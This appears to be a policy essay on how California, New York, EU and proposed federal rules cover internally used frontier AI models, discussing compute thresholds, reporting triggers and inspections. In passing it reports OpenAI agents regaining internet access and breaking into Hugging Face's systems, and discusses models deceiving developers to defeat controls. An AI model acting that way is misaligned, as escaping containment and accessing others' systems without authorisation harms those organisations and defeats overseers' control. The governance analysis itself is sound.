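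OpenAI interprets these duties narrowly in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies to externally deployed models and "in some cases" to internal models that might get around oversight. California's law gives that risk as one example of the internal risks a framework must address. An employee could also create a catastrophic risk by using an internal model to plan a cyberattack.

### The incident California's law did not cover

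California found that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has blamed the law's reliance on computing power (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He also said that Anthropic does not have other developers' training figures, so OpenAI or the state would need to confirm his explanation.

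A lower compute threshold might not have made a difference. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth category could plausibly have applied.

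In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). To cover a similar break-in reliably, legislators would have to change both the compute threshold and the definition of an incident. A duty to report whenever a model accesses another organisation's computers without authorisation would be simple to understand and would not depend on the amount of damage.

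### The proposed federal law

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, which could ask for their code, training data and weights. Developers that did not comply could not deploy their models.

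The bill defines deployment as releasing a model or providing access to it outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that the ban on deployment therefore gives the government no leverage over a company that uses a model only internally. The department could still ask for information, but only if it knew which company to ask. This is an odd result, because the bill directs evaluators to look for scheming and loss of control, both of which could occur before a model leaves the company.

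By December 2026 the bill had not become law, and the federal review of new models was still voluntary. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome. Companies therefore have to prepare for state rules that the federal government may try to overturn. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that disagreements over definitions and scope may seem small but have often blocked legislation.

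### One model under each law

Suppose a large American developer with staff in California, New York and Dublin trains a model using 3×10²⁶ operations. In March 2027 staff begin using the model for real work, and in May they start using it to train its successor. The company gives the first model to ten partners in July and releases it to the public in September. The table assumes that the federal bill has also become law without changes.

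| Step | EU AI Act | California and New York | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training begins | Notice to the Commission once the company knows the model will pass 10²⁵ operations, if it plans to sell the model in Europe | The company needs a safety framework and must register in New York | The company must hand over code, data and weights if asked |
| March: staff use | Disputed, and only for use in Dublin | Summaries of internal risk assessments, and a review if use is "extensive" | No new duty |
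| May: work on the successor | Still disputed, though the exemption for scientific research probably does not apply | Probably "extensive" use, but the company decides | No new duty |
| July: ten partners | Full duties for a model on the market if any partner is in the EU | A public transparency report, unless the partners mainly develop or evaluate the model | The company may not provide the model unless it has complied |
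| September: public release | Full duties, if they did not already apply | Another report if the model has changed substantially since July | The same condition as in July |

The step in May could matter most for the two dangers Stix and colleagues describe, yet none of the four texts clearly requires a new report before it happens. California's office might learn of it from a summary in June or later, and the company would choose how much that summary disclosed. The step is realistic, since Anthropic is already delegating a growing share of AI development to its models. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025.

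In July, whether the company has deployed the model under California and New York law depends on why its partners are using it. The company has deployed it if they use it to find flaws in their own software, as Anthropic's Glasswing partners did, but not if they mainly look for weaknesses in the model. Many early-access programmes serve both purposes, so a company might describe a commercial preview as an evaluation to postpone its public report.

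### The same model with less computing power

Now suppose the company uses a more efficient method and trains an equally capable model with 8×10²⁵ operations. The European duties stay the same, because this is still eight times the EU threshold. But the model is not a frontier model under California or New York law, so neither state requires a transparency report on it, even after the September release. The federal bill does not apply either.

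The company may have other models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it could still be a frontier developer. Even then, California only encourages the company to report incidents involving smaller models. The model's status could also change while staff are using it, because the state laws count later training toward the threshold. More than 2×10²⁵ further operations of reinforcement learning would make it a frontier model.

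The lower figure is realistic. On 4 December, McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, IT之家 reports. backslashN (2026) cites a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning, in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum discussion. Another participant noted that the largest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

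Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. A model that uses 500 billion parameters at a time and trains on 27 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The formula leaves out the quality of the data and the training method, which can make one model much more capable than another of the same size. Ball (2025) estimated in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that algorithms were becoming about 400 percent more efficient each year. If that means a fivefold improvement, a model that takes 3×10²⁶ operations to train one year would take 6×10²⁵ the next, which is below the states' threshold.

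Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, though it thinks the change would affect its own models more than most competitors'. At a fivefold improvement each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset only about 17 months of progress. A fixed threshold can also become too broad, which is one of Ball's objections. As computing gets cheaper, small companies may cross it with models that are no longer near the frontier.

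Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a stronger model. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which can add important abilities later. Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly, but staff can run them only once the model exists.

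Compute is still useful because a company can estimate it before training starts. Under California's law, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards. It must take into account whether companies can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can check. A low compute threshold for basic duties, with capability tests to decide on stricter ones, would let companies predict whether the basic duties apply and tie the stricter duties to what a model can do.

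### Changes between assessments

Even a model that is clearly within a law's scope may change after its assessment. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February with new training data, tools and tasks. By March it may be much more capable, but if each change looked minor, the company's own criteria may never have triggered another review. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users arose in much the same way.

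California and New York let each company decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The European Code of Practice does more to address gradual change by listing extra tools and more computing power during use as possible reasons for an update, but the provider still judges whether the change is material. In its framework, OpenAI promises to consider updating the reports on its most capable models at least every six months under the European rules. Its agents went from regaining internet access to breaking into Hugging Face in only a few days, so monitoring has to catch such problems long before the next scheduled review.

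### What regulators can find out

The information a regulator receives depends heavily on whether a model is on the market. In Europe, regulators receive a detailed report on a marketed model's risks and abilities. If a company uses a model only internally, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures. Regulators can request more, but they may not know that the model exists.

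The 2026 report *Trust but Verify*, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach. Legislators face a dilemma similar to Collingridge's. They could pass ineffective rules if they act too early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. The report argues that SB 53 can provide evidence for better laws, because companies disclose their practices and the state can check those disclosures.

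Critics say the law requires too little checking. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A California State Assembly analysis acknowledged that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose, and before passing it, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The critics are right about the current law, which requires summaries of internal-use assessments but not the test data behind them. *Trust but Verify* itself concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation system.

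### The case for earlier duties, and the costs

One remedy is to apply duties from the start of training. This would cover models that a company never releases and avoid most disputes over what counts as deployment. Researchers could object that they often abandon experiments, and that safety studies sometimes require a model that behaves badly. If each experiment needed official approval, small teams might avoid useful work.

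One way to limit that burden may be to match precautions to risk, as the NIH rules on recombinant DNA did. An AI law could require secure testing and incident reports for large training runs without requiring approval for each one. Stix and colleagues found other useful precedents in the rules for dangerous microbes, new chemicals and pesticides, which allow oversight to begin before a product is on sale.

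Kwon and Casper suggest basing another trigger on what the system does. A company might have to assess a model before giving it access to sensitive infrastructure or relying on it for important work, even if the company still calls the project research. In the example above, this would require a review by May at the latest. This trigger would depend on the company reporting such uses honestly. A limit on the total computing used to run a model would be easier to verify but might cover many harmless uses.

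New York will know which large developers it regulates, but not which internal models they have. The least burdensome remedy is probably to register each major model in a short confidential entry listing its training compute, main uses and level of access. These entries would help the state decide where to ask questions, but companies would have to keep them up to date. If the register were stolen, competitors or foreign governments would learn which models were worth trying to steal.

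Inspectors could verify more than a register allows. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear power stations, where they can see monitoring data as it comes in. Inspectors at an AI company would need to understand a rapidly changing technology, and the government would have to compete with the company to hire them. They would also have access to valuable trade secrets.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the missing material was important. Trade secrets are therefore a better argument against publishing evidence than against letting an inspector see it. Even with access, METR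 and Anthropic's own researchers remained uncertain how to interpret much of the removed evidence.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. This could help outsiders learn what a useful inspection requires, but the companies that refuse inspection may be the ones that most need it. A law could make access compulsory and punish false statements, while requiring inspectors to keep commercial information confidential.

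Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. He would regulate the whole company, including its internal deployment and research practices, instead of each model. This would avoid arguments about when one model becomes another. Government would authorise competing private bodies to certify companies that volunteered, and certified companies would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. But that protection gives a company little reason to improve the safety of models that have no customers. Certifiers competing for business may also be tempted to set easy standards, though Ball's plan includes safeguards against this.

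Any of these duties would need penalties large enough to affect a company's decisions. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about the list price of the AI that 420 OpenAI researchers would use in one day at the company's median rate. A larger fine would help only if someone discovered the violation, so whistleblower protection is especially important for internal models. A company that depends on future sales might also take the rules more seriously if a regulator could delay its next release until it corrected a violation. That threat would have little effect on a company that planned to keep its best model for itself.
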